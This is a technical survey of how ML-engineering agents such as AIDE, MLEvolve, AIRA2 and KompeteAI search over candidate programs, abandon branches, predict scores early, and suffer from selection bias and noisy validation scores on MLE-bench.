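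The best program therefore receives at least 44% of the edits on average in the last phase. By contrast, under AIRA2's rule, the best program's chance of selection falls if the population grows.

Du and colleagues used exp(*H*) to measure how concentration changed during the search, where *H* = −Σ *π*ᵢ ln *π*ᵢ and *π*ᵢ is the share of recent edits that went to branch *i*. The value is 4 when edits are divided equally among four branches, and it approaches 1 as one branch receives nearly all of them. It fell from 4.8 to 2.8 in MLEvolve but stayed near 4.3 in ordinary MCTS. This confirms that the schedule narrows the search as intended, but only the medal rates can show whether narrowing helps.

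### How much the graph contributes

AutoMLGen won medals in 36.4% of runs on the full MLE-bench, using DeepSeek-R1 and a 12-hour limit. ML-Master reached 29.3% with the same limit and a version of the same model. To find the source of the improvement, Du and colleagues added AutoMLGen's components in stages and ran each stage once on the 22 Lite tasks. Plain MCTS won nine medals. Adding a prepared collection of machine-learning advice raised the total to 11, intra-branch evolution raised it to 13, and the two ways of borrowing across branches raised it to 15.

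That last increase is probably an overestimate. Over three runs, the complete agent averaged 62.1% on the same 22 tasks, or between 13 and 14 medals, so the run with 15 was better than usual. If the average is used instead of that run, borrowing across branches adds less than one medal.

MLEvolve did much better, reaching a medal rate of 65.3% on the full benchmark in 12 hours with Gemini 3.1 Pro and one GPU. It won medals in 80.3% of runs on low-complexity tasks, 64.0% on medium and 46.7% on high. The next best agent in the comparison by Du and colleagues reached 63.1% in 24 hours, but it used a different backbone, so the two-point lead is no evidence for graph search.

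Their ablation is more direct. Without the graph and the selection schedule, MLEvolve's medal rate on the Lite tasks fell from 81.8% to 68.2%, or from 18 tasks to 15. The team then switched off individual mechanisms on nine tasks:

| Version | Tasks with a medal | Average share of human competitors beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Complete MLEvolve | 6 of 9 | 82.4% |
| Without intra-branch evolution | 3 of 9 | 75.0% |
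| Without cross-branch reference | 5 of 9 | 75.9% |
| Without the elite list | 5 of 9 | 71.4% |

Removing intra-branch evolution lost the most medals. This mechanism shows the backbone the recent history of its own branch, which a harness could also do in an ordinary tree. Cross-branch reference, which connects branches, accounted for one medal. With nine tasks, none of these differences is reliable, and neither agent's ablations give strong evidence that ideas from other branches raised the scores.

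Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared MLEvolve on one GPU with AIRA2 on eight, running both on MLE-bench-30 with Gemini 3.0 Pro. After 24 hours, both had a medal rate of 57.8%, but AIRA2 had the higher percentile rank, 71.8 against 64.1. With one GPU, AIRA2 had a medal rate of only 41.1% and a percentile rank of 56.8. Its evaluation method sets aside a fifth of the training data, which may explain part of the difference, but AIRA2 clearly relies on having several GPUs.

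MLEvolve also works outside machine learning. In a comparison with AlphaEvolve and several other systems, it had the best result on 11 of 15 mathematical problems from AlphaEvolve's tests. Some margins were tiny, such as 2.63598 against AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 for packing circles in a square. MLEvolve used a newer backbone model, so these results do not separate the benefit of the graph from that of a better model.

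### What recombination costs

Crossover can combine two good programs into a bad one. If two moderation programs each train a large model in five hours, a child that trains both models and averages their predictions needs ten hours, which is over AIRA2's nine-hour limit. Crossover also abandons AIDE's rule of one change per edit, so even when the child runs, it is hard to tell from its score which parts helped.

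A hidden fault can also spread through crossover. Suppose one program splits the moderation data at random instead of by rule, which inflates its validation score. It ranks well and often becomes a parent. A crossover that keeps its validation code also gets an inflated score and can pass the fault to a line of programs that previously had a sound split. In a tree without borrowing, the faulty code would stay among the first program's descendants. AIRA2 avoids this problem because its programs do not compute their own scores. MLEvolve uses a separate language-model call to look for leakage between training and validation data, but the published ablations do not test how well this check works.

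The other danger is that one family of programs fills the population. In a population of five with *T* = 0.2, the top-scoring program is the parent of most new programs. If its children score almost as well, each replaces the weakest member, and after four replacements every program descends from the same one. Crossover then combines near-copies. Islands delay this, but they divide the budget, so at 20 candidates a day, four islands would have only five each.

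Separate populations may also be less varied than they look, because the same backbone writes the programs in all of them. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) studied agents that tried to invent new methods for five research problems. One problem was to train a model on new tasks without losing its old skills. Across the more than 20 runs they examined on this problem, the agents gave their methods different names, but every method added small trainable parts to an existing model and penalised changes to its important parameters. These were single agents without a population, so the study doesn't measure takeover, but it suggests that four islands could begin with versions of the same idea.

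Evolutionary systems outside machine-learning engineering provide more direct evidence. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four such systems on mathematical and competitive-programming problems. Each run had 100 iterations, but the chain of edits from the starting program to the winner had a median length of only six in mathematics and four in programming. Most iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program. Some of that is unavoidable, since it is impossible to tell in advance which edits will fail.

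About 30% of the lines that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run. Restoring a line can make sense if the surrounding program has changed, but a rate that high suggests that the systems often repeated earlier attempts. Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to classify every edit. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

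## How branches are abandoned

An agent that can run only 20 candidates a day has to give up on most of what it starts. This can happen in four ways. The search policy can direct edits away from a branch because its reward is low. A rule can close a candidate after a set number of failures. The harness can stop a run partway through training, or the agent can reject an idea without running it. Giving up earlier wastes less time on bad ideas but leaves less evidence that they are bad.

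Starvation results from the greedy policy or the UCT formula, without a separate rule. Under UCT, the search can still return to a starved branch, but it usually can't reopen one that a rule has closed.

### Rules that close a candidate

ML-Master has two closing rules. One is for working programs that have stopped improving. After the *i*-th attempt to improve a candidate, the harness computes Δᵢ, the relative gain over the best ancestor on the path. It closes the candidate when

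Σᵢ 1[Δᵢ < *t*] > *τ*,

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of attempts that gained less than *t*. Liu and colleagues set *t* = 0.001 and *τ* = 3, so the fourth failure closes the candidate. Their formula counts all failures, but their description of the settings allows up to three consecutive ones. If only consecutive failures count, a single success resets the tally.

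ML-Master's other rule closes a broken program once more than 20 consecutive debugging operations have led to it. Each sequence of repairs also ends at a depth of three, presumably so the search can work on something else before returning to the fault.

Jiang and colleagues gave AIDE a limit on successive repairs but no rule for abandoning a working program. The limit was 20 in the original MLE-bench experiments and in the AIDE runs that *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) used for comparison. A single bug could therefore take up 20 runs in a row. Those runs use little time if the program crashes within seconds, but a great deal if it trains for hours and then fails while writing its predictions.

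KompeteAI, the agent that Kulibaba and colleagues built, reduces the compute used on such failures. During debugging, it cuts the number of training iterations to a minimum, then restores the original settings once the program works. If the same error keeps coming back, it stops repairing the code and writes it again. On average, the agent discarded 19.6% of its ideas because it could not get them to work. It also stops trying to merge the same two candidates after a set number of failures.

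If three expansions in a row fail to improve a branch's best score, MLEvolve first has its backbone model review the branch's recent history. Later in the run, when other branches have produced strong programs, the model can also borrow from them. If the best score in the whole search has not improved for six steps, the agent merges work from several branches into a new one, which it may do at most twice. ML-Master responds to roughly the same signal, a lack of improvement, by closing the candidate. In MLEvolve, a branch that borrowing doesn't help will probably receive few further edits, because late in the search most edits go to the three best programs.

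### A good branch closed by mistake

These rules treat a measured failure as a real one. Suppose every edit to a program truly raises its score by 0.002, but each measurement carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005. The scores are close to 1, so a relative gain of 0.001 is also about 0.001 in absolute terms. If the ancestor's recorded score is accurate, an edit counts as a failure when

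0.002 + noise < 0.001,

that is, when the noise is below −0.001, or 0.2 standard deviations below zero. For normally distributed noise, the chance is 42%. Four independent edits all fail with probability 0.42⁴, or about 3%.

Now suppose noise made the ancestor's recorded score 0.010 too high. The next edits have to beat that score, so an edit fails unless noise raises its own score by at least 0.009. The chance of failure rises to 96%, and four edits in a row fail about 86% of the time. The table also shows the same calculation for edits that have no effect.

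| True gain per edit | Ancestor's recorded score | One edit fails | Four in a row fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | accurate | 42% | 3% |
| 0 | accurate | 58% | 11% |
| 0.002 | 0.010 too high | 96% | 86% |
| 0 | 0.010 too high | 99% | 95% |

Whether the rule closes a branch depends far more on luck in the ancestor's score than on the quality of the edits. When that score is accurate, the rule rarely closes a good candidate after four edits, but it keeps a useless one open 89% of the time. When the score is too high, the rule closes nearly every candidate. The threshold of 0.001 is a fifth of the noise, so a few runs cannot distinguish a gain of 0.002 from no gain.

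Allowing more failed edits before abandoning a branch barely helps. With the lucky ancestor, eight edits in a row would still all fail 75% of the time. Running the ancestor again would help more, since an accurate score lowers the chance of four straight failures to 3%. The error also affects the whole branch, because ML-Master compares each new program with the best ancestor on its path. Five successive real gains of 0.002 would only raise the true score to the recorded one. An overestimate of two standard deviations is plausible, since the best score in a search is often best partly by luck.

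The ambiguity in ML-Master's rule also affects how often good candidates are closed. With an accurate ancestor and eight attempts, the chance of at least four failures in total (the formula's condition) is about 45%, but the chance of four consecutive failures (the text's condition) is only about 10%. Implementing the formula would therefore close this good candidate over four times as often as following the text.

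Under MLEvolve's rule, the lucky score would make the branch look stagnant after three edits about 84% of the time. This mistake would do less harm, because the branch would stay open and receive ideas from elsewhere. But the rule has no minimum gain, so a lucky improvement of 0.0001 resets the count, and the rule can miss a stalled branch.

### Cheaper tests

A harness can save much more time if it doesn't finish every run. The simplest shortcut is to train on a sample of the rows or for fewer epochs (passes through the training data). If running time grows in proportion to both, training on a tenth of the data for a fifth of the epochs takes a fiftieth of the time. The scores will be lower than after full training, but that doesn't matter if the candidates still rank in the same order.

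Successive halving applies this idea in rounds. It resembles the sequential halving that ReSCALE used to divide trials among options, except that here the harness divides training time. Suppose eight drafts each need four hours of training, or 32 hours in total. The harness proceeds as follows:

1. It trains all eight for half an hour and keeps the best four.
2. It trains those four for another half-hour and keeps the best two.
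3. It trains those two for another hour and keeps the better one.
4. It trains the last one for its remaining two hours.

If each program can save its state and resume, the rounds take 4, 2, 2 and 2 hours, for a total of 10. If the programs had to restart in every round, the total would be 16 hours, still half the original time.

A third method uses the shape of the learning curve, the graph of score against training time. Suppose a model's error after *e* epochs is *a* + *b*/√*e*, where *a* is the error it eventually approaches and *b* is the part training can remove. A small model has *a* = 0.28 and *b* = 0.04, while a large one has *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.20.

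| Epochs | Error of the small model | Error of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Successive halving with a first round of one epoch would drop the large model, although it is clearly better after 16. A rule that extrapolates the curve would keep it. Under this formula, the error after 16 epochs equals 1.5 times the error after four minus half the error after one, which gives 0.29 for the small model and 0.25 for the large one. However, the harness would need the right formula. Extrapolation also magnifies noise, so a mistake of 0.01 in the four-epoch measurement shifts the forecast by 0.015.

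Large models that start slowly are the best-known case of a misleading early ranking, but there are others. Simple methods do relatively well on a small sample of the data. With a tenth of the moderation task's training file, about 200 comments, logistic regression might beat a language model that would win with all 2,029. Techniques against overfitting may also look more useful on a sample than on the full data. Stopping a run early can mislead too, because many programs shrink their training steps on a schedule that ends with the final epoch. If the harness cuts such a run off halfway, the model never gets the small final steps, and its score looks worse than that of a program designed to finish in half the time.

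### Stopping a run while it is going

*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes an agent with a separate controller for stopping runs. At intervals, the controller looks at the job's log, its use of the GPU, its scores and its saved files. A growing log shows only that the job is active, whereas a better score or a newly saved model shows progress. The controller estimates when the job will next produce something useful and then makes one of three decisions:

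- It lets the job continue.
- It gives the job a limited time to reach a measurable target.
- It stops the job and asks the agent for a new plan.

The controller favours stopping a job when signs of trouble persist over several checks and the job has produced nothing the agent could reuse. Slow progress alone is not a reason to stop. In a task on telling icebergs from ships in radar images, for example, the controller ended a job that was using the CPU but not the GPU.

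The Huawei team removed the controller and ran the agent three times on the 22 Lite tasks. The medal rate fell from 80.3% to 69.7%, a difference of between two and three tasks. The controller helped most when training took a long time. Without it, the median time to a first medal rose from 5.2 to 8.1 hours on a task with photographs of the retina, but only from 2.1 to 2.4 hours on one with toxic comments. The controller also decides which jobs may start and how they share the GPUs, so early stopping may account for only part of the benefit.

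The same agent can return to abandoned work and try a different approach, because it saves its code, trained models and intermediate files whenever it obtains a result. In the iceberg task, it restored an earlier state after further neural networks brought no improvement, and trained decision-tree models on the saved networks' output. Over the whole run, the validation error fell from 0.110 to 0.060. Complete copies of every state would have filled about 2,205 gigabytes across 33 tasks, but the agent reduced this to 189 gigabytes by storing only the changes.

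A time limit can cause a good choice to be rejected. One experiment took seven decisions from a run on a tabular task and replayed four alternatives from each, three times, with up to four hours per replay. At one decision point, the agent's original choice led to a worse score in all three replays. One of these replays ran out of time, so instability was partly to blame. But in the original run, the same choice led to a better result after 5.26 hours, longer than the replays were allowed to run.

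### KompeteAI's forecasts from partial training

KompeteAI, an agent by Kulibaba and colleagues, trains each new candidate for fewer epochs than normal, then has a language model predict its final score from its description, early scores and logs. The language model also receives two kinds of reference. The first is a set of two to five complex programs of different types, which the agent has trained on a basic version of the data. The second is a standard model trained on the same prepared features as the candidate, which shows whether a poor score is due to the features or the new model. The agent then spends its time on the candidates with the best predicted scores.

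The predicted order was close to the real one on five competitions. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.876. Kendall's *τ* was 0.729, so the model put about 86% of pairs in the right order. The forecasts were slightly too low for the best programs and sometimes too high for weak ones. However, the test was small, and the coefficients for three of the competitions are consistent with samples of only five to seven programs each. The real order was also based on validation scores, so these correlations do not directly measure how well the model predicts performance on test data.

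In a fixed time budget, KompeteAI completed an average of 12.5 iterations, each with a round of new ideas and a round of merging. It completed 4.1 without the forecasts, and 1.8 without either the forecasts or the faster debugging.

The additional iterations also led to better programs. Without the forecasts, the share of human competitors that KompeteAI beat fell from 47.6% to 41.6% on 15 older Kaggle tasks, and from 14.0% to 7.4% on 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025. These figures average three runs, with a reported spread of about 1.5 points, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Kulibaba and colleagues, whose runs lasted six hours, warn that errors in the forecasts may build up over longer searches.

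### Rejecting an idea before it runs

An agent can skip even the short run. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models two programs for the same task and asked which would score higher. The 18,438 pairs came from runs of AIDE and a related agent on 26 MLE-bench tasks. The models also received a written report on the data, which included observations such as one class being rare.

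DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly in 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8%. Always choosing the more complicated program was right in 50.8%, about chance. In a comparison of inputs, adding the data report to the code raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%. A report on the wrong data gave no real benefit, which suggests that the model was using the report's content.

The validation score from a real run, which can take hours to obtain, identified the program with the better test score in only 72.2% of pairs. Guessing gets 50%, so the language model, at 61.5%, achieved about half of the validation score's improvement over chance, and did so in seconds. The model was less helpful with longer lists. When it ranked five programs, it put the best one first 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

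Zheng and colleagues added this judgement to AIDE and called the result ForeAgent. At each improvement step, the backbone writes ten candidates, the language model compares them in pairs, and the harness runs only the winner. A comparison counts only if the model's stated confidence reaches 0.7. On five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit, ForeAgent considered 3.2 times as many candidates as AIDE, reached its peak about six times as fast, and beat 6% more human competitors. Because each task was run only three times, the speed-up is more convincing than the gain in final performance.

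Newer models predict better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how much each idea would change a program's score, rather than to choose between two programs. The 269 ideas covered eight Lite tasks. The models saw the current program and its score, the idea, and the code that would implement it.

| Model | *R*² | Correct direction | Share of the best idea's gain |
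|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

*R*² measures how closely the predictions follow the real changes, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. The last column shows its square root. If predictions and results follow a normal distribution, the gain over the average idea from a model's first choice is, on average, √*R*² times the gain from the best idea. The best of ten ideas is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, so running only Opus 5.5's first choice would yield about 1.08 standard deviations, or 70% of the benefit, with a tenth of the training time needed to run all ten.

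That estimate is probably optimistic for a real search. Bansal and colleagues had half of the ideas written to lower the score, which may make the direction of the change easier to guess than when every edit is meant to help. They also started from programs near the middle of the leaderboard, where large gains are still possible. Most changes late in a search are small, and the models were less accurate on small changes. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus 5.5 having an *R*² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds.

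All five models underestimated large changes in score. When an idea raised the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 and Kimi K3 about 0.5. This is harmless if the agent only ranks ideas and the predictions all shrink in the same proportion. But an agent that runs an idea only when the predicted gain exceeds a fixed threshold will reject some of the most valuable ones.

### Predicting the error message as well as the score

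A predicted score can help an agent choose a program but not repair it, so *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to predict everything a program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. The model had four billion parameters and learned from 497,056 programs that AIDE had run on 17 Lite tasks. On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, its predicted output matched the real output in 77.9% of cases. It correctly predicted the type of error, or that there would be none, in 86.4%. A much larger model without this training matched the output in 41.1%.

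The score predictions are less impressive. They fell within 5% of the real score in 78.1% of cases, but assuming a typical score for the task did so in 55.2%. Predictions within 5% can also still rank a candidate that scores 0.85 above one that scores 0.86. The training set contains about 29,000 runs per task, so the results don't show how well the model would do on a task outside its training data.

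During the search, AIDE writes four candidates at each step, and Ko and colleagues use the predictions to pick one. The harness then decides whether to run it:

- If the model has low confidence in its prediction, the harness runs the program.
- If the model predicts a new best score, the harness runs the program whatever the confidence, because the final submission needs a real score.
- If the model predicts that the program will exceed the time limit, the harness never runs it.
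- Otherwise, the agent treats the predicted output as real and plans its next edit from it.

The confidence threshold depends on the predicted result. Programs that crash usually do so within seconds, so the harness can run many of the programs predicted to fail and get the exact error messages. A successful program may train for hours, so the harness accepts predictions of success at a lower confidence.

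With a 12-hour limit and three runs on each of the 17 tasks, the best version performed 22.1% better on average than AIDE without predictions and spent less time running programs. The weak point is the rule on time limits. If the model wrongly predicts that a slow but good program will time out, the harness never runs the program, so the mistake goes undetected.

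## Noisy scores and the selection of lucky candidates

Even a program that trains to the end gets an uncertain score. Part of the uncertainty comes from which rows are in the validation set. If a classifier is right in 90% of all possible cases and the harness tests it on 900 rows, the measured accuracy varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900), or 0.01. With 100 rows, the standard deviation is 0.03. The rest of the uncertainty comes from chance in training, such as the random starting values of a neural network.

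For a single program, these errors are as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But a search compares many programs and keeps the one with the highest score, which is often partly due to luck.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an agent writes 50 programs, each with a true score of 0.80, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's validation score averages about 0.822. On new data, the winner will average 0.80. The difference of 0.022 is called selection bias, or the winner's curse.

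For *K* equally good candidates and noise with standard deviation *e*, the bias is *e*·*κ*, where *κ* is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | *κ* | Bias when *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.032 |

The bias grows quickly over the first few candidates and slowly after that. It is also proportional to the noise, so using a quarter as many validation rows doubles the part that comes from the choice of rows.

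Real candidates differ in quality, so the best score usually reflects some skill as well as luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two with a formula from animal breeding. If the candidates' true scores have standard deviation *s*, the real share of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

When *s* and *e* are both 0.01, half of the lead is real. The top-scoring of 50 candidates appears to be 0.032 above average but is really 0.016 above. If *s* is only 0.005, the real share falls to a fifth, and the winner's apparent lead of 0.025 is really 0.005. The top score is still the best guess either way, but luck plays a larger part when the candidates are close in quality. They tend to be close late in a search, when most edits are small adjustments to a good program.

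Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of questions. Such a loop is a greedy search over instructions instead of programs. With 16 questions in the reused set, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

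### Why related candidates soften the error

The first example assumed independent errors. If all candidates use the same validation rows and those rows happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. A candidate can get ahead by luck only through the part of its error that the others don't share. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation *ρ*, the part that affects the ranking has a standard deviation of *e*·√(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.01, that is 0.0032, and the bias for the best of 50 falls from 0.022 to 0.007.

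Tree search produces correlated errors when the split is fixed, because a child that differs from its parent in one setting will get most of the same rows right and wrong.

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured selection bias in their own AutoML system, which had mistakenly chosen its models by test score. The bias grew from 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with two candidates to 0.27 with 80. This was about five times smaller than predicted by the common approximation *κ* ≈ √(2 ln *K*), where *K* is the number of candidates. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference to scoring all candidates on the same test rows. That probably explains most of it, but the approximation is also about a fifth too high for 80 candidates, and models too weak to compete for first place reduce the bias further.

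Even a bias this small can change which system comes out ahead when systems perform similarly. Choosing by test score added 4.8 percentage points to the share of datasets on which the system beat two established competing systems.

If each program makes its own validation split, as in AIDE, the candidates are no longer scored on the same rows, and much of this protection disappears. A program can then rank first because its split was easy.

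### How luck leads to a worse program

An inflated score makes the submitted program worse only when it leads the agent to choose a worse program over a better one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls this overtuning and distinguishes it from a validation score that is merely too optimistic. In the example with 50 equal programs, the winner's score is too optimistic, but the program is as good as any other.

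Suppose the agent has a program whose true score is 0.80 and has measured it accurately. Every later candidate has a true score of 0.78, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.01. A candidate takes the lead only if its measured score is too high by more than two standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.3%. The chance that at least one candidate does so is 21% after 10 candidates, 68% after 50 and 90% after 100. A longer search is therefore more likely to return a worse program, even though none of the candidates has adapted to the validation data.

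Uneven noise makes the search more likely to select a lucky candidate. A program that tests itself on a small split is more likely to get an extreme score than one that uses five-fold cross-validation, so the search tends to favour programs with the least accurate scores.

In a tree, a lucky program also becomes a parent. Greedy search applies all further edits to it, and its inflated score makes good edits look like failures, as in the earlier example of a branch closed by mistake. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. With 16 questions, the current version's score was inflated by about 14 points after 11 to 20 rounds. It is less clear whether this made the loops miss real improvements, because most rewrites after the first round were harmful and the inflated score made those harder to accept too. MCTS is less exposed to lock-in because it ranks branches by their average reward.

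### What AIRA-dojo could gain from perfect scores

Toledo and colleagues compared each agent's actual medal rate with its perceived medal rate, the rate it would have if its validation scores were its test scores. AIDE's perceived rate kept rising throughout the 24-hour runs, while its actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly. The gap was smaller for agents with AIRA-dojo's operators, but it grew to about the same size as AIDE's when the team extended the runs to 90 hours. In those longer runs, the greedy agent's actual rate peaked at about 53% and then declined, while its perceived rate kept rising.

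To measure how much the misleading scores hurt performance, the team reran the searches with test scores, which no real agent can access. The table shows how much the medal rate rose when the agent used test scores both to steer the search and to choose the final program.

| Agent | Gain in medal rate |
|---|---|
| MCTS | 9.4 points |
| Evolution | 12.4 points |
| Greedy search with AIRA-dojo's operators | 15 points |
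| Greedy search with AIDE's operators | 16.6 points |

In a second experiment, the agents searched with validation scores as usual, and only the final choice used test scores (oracle selection). This raised the medal rate by 9 to 11.6 points. It recovered the whole difference for MCTS and evolution, and more than 60% of it for the greedy agents. The trees already contained better programs than the ones the agents submitted. The greedy agents, unlike the others, also lost several points because validation scores had led them to edit the wrong programs.

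In ordinary runs, MCTS had a medal rate of 47.7% and greedy search with the same operators had 45.5%. Adding the gains from perfect scores puts greedy search ahead, with about 60% against 57% for MCTS. The small advantage of MCTS in ordinary runs may therefore come from coping better with noise, though differences of two or three points are too small to be sure.

Grading the three candidates with the highest validation scores and keeping the best result raised the medal rate by about 10 points, almost as much as oracle selection did. Three random candidates did worse, so the validation scores contain useful information.

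The program with the higher validation score was the better one in only 72.2% of the pairs that Zheng and colleagues tested. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between validation and test scores. Choosing the candidate with the top validation score would then give about 64% of the improvement from choosing by test score.

All the oracle figures overstate what better selection could achieve, because test scores are noisy too. With 50 equally good programs and the same amount of noise in the test data, oracle selection would also pick a program that scored 0.822, although the true score of all 50 is 0.80. A method that knew every program's true quality would therefore gain less than 9 to 11.6 points. The results with three submissions also overstate the possible gain, because the agent gets three chances to be lucky on the test data.

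### AIRA2's evaluation protocol

In AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took scoring out of the agent's hands. Before the search begins, they divide the labelled data at random into three parts and use the same division for every candidate and every run:

- The agent trains its models on 80% of the rows and can see their labels.
- The harness scores each candidate on another 10% and uses the result to steer the search. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
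- The harness uses the last 10% only once, to choose the final program. Neither the agent nor the search policy sees any result from these rows before then.

The harness computes every score, so a program cannot report its own. The AIRA2 team calls this protocol Hidden Consistent Evaluation. The final program doesn't retrain on the 20% of labelled data the harness held back, which puts AIRA2 at a disadvantage against agents that use all of it.

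For comparison, the team ran a version in which the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. The table gives average percentile ranks on MLE-bench-30.

| Time | With the protocol | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 |

In the text of the paper, the gains are slightly smaller, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The standard errors are about four points, so the benefit is clear with either set of figures. The medal rate at 72 hours was 61.1% with the protocol and 47.5% without it.

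Most of the difference was already there after three hours, so a decline late in the search can't be the main cause. One possible cause is that agents without the protocol often used five-fold cross-validation, which leaves time for fewer candidates. The protocol also blocks some false scores caused by bugs. The comparison removed every part of the protocol at once, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed.

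### Overfitting or inconsistent measurement

Toledo and colleagues attribute the decline in their long runs to overfitting, in which the agents gradually fitted their programs to the particular validation rows. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead blame inconsistent measurement, arguing that programs scored themselves on different splits and produced some scores that were high by luck, which steered the search in the wrong direction.

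AIRA2 uses separate data for search and final choice, so its runs can be used to test whether agents overfit to the search data. If they did, the candidate with the best search score would do steadily worse on the test data as the run went on, and a candidate chosen on unseen data would do better. Instead, test results kept improving over 72 hours even when the team chose by search score, and choosing on the unseen data made almost no difference. AIRA2's gap to oracle selection was about four percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

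This is good evidence that AIRA2 had not overfitted to its search data after three days on eight GPUs. It also suggests that the separate data used for the final choice contributed little to the protocol's gain. That gain must have come almost entirely from the fixed split, the hidden labels and the external scoring.

The evidence for a decline without the protocol is weaker. The percentile rank fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, well within the margin of error, so the averages show stagnation rather than decline.

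The experiment also doesn't rule out overfitting in AIRA-dojo, where the programs had the validation labels. An AIRA2 agent sees only one score on the hidden rows for each candidate, which gives it little to fit. An agent with the labels can study individual mistakes and adjust its code to them. Even with hidden labels, a search that runs for weeks would score candidates on the same rows many more times, and AIRA2 warns that true overfitting may appear with more compute. An average over 30 tasks could also hide overfitting on the few tasks with very little data.

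An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, shows that a consistent measure does not prevent overfitting. A coding agent was given the results of six models on 107 tasks and had to find a method for selecting 32 of the tasks and predicting a model's overall score from them. The harness always tested each method by fitting it to five of the models and predicting the sixth. Over 34 attempts, the agent reduced the validation error from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Overfitting was easy here because the validation set had only six models and the agent could see their results. AIRA2 had far more validation rows in most tasks and kept their labels hidden.

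The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is inconsistent measurement, every candidate should be scored on the same split. If it is overfitting, the harness could give each candidate a new split so that programs can't adapt to one set of rows, but the ranking would become noisier because the candidates would no longer share their errors. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) lists new splits among the proposed remedies for overtuning, notes that researchers have not agreed on a solution, and warns that the effect may become visible only after many evaluations. In one setting, with three runs, Hu and Tang drew new questions for every round, and the final result was no better.

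### Independent attempts and one continuous session

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, researchers at Apple and EPFL measured the gap to oracle selection for five ways of organising a coding agent's work. Each used GLM 5.2 for 24 hours on the same 29 tasks. In the first four, the agent worked in separate sessions of up to six hours, each producing one candidate. In the last, it worked in one continuous session and could submit any number of candidates. The figures are average percentile ranks, with 95% confidence intervals for the gap.

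| Method | Chosen by validation score | Chosen by test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Greedy search | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| Always editing the latest program | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |

The best programs from the independent attempts were about as good as those from the continuous session (71.0 against 71.2). Almost all of the five-point difference in the submitted results came from choosing the wrong program to submit.

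The team suggests that scores from independent attempts are not comparable. Each attempt designs its own validation split, whereas a continuous session usually keeps the one it started with. This explanation fits the AIRA2 result, but the team presents it as a hypothesis. If it is right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods rather than the number of candidates, which the team did not test.

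A small gap can also mean that the candidates differ little. Always editing the latest program produced a gap of only 2.2 points, but its best programs were weaker than those of the other four methods. When the candidates are all versions of one program, the choice among them has little effect on the result.

### Remedies and their costs

Several methods can reduce the noise or its effect on the final choice, but most take computing time that the agent could otherwise spend on new candidates.

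| Remedy | Additional training | What it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every candidate with *m* random seeds and average the scores | *m* − 1 runs per candidate | Chance in training, by a factor of √*m* | Luck in the choice of validation rows |
| Five-fold cross-validation | Four runs per candidate | Luck in the choice of rows, by a factor of up to √5, since every labelled row serves for validation | Overfitting to the labelled data |
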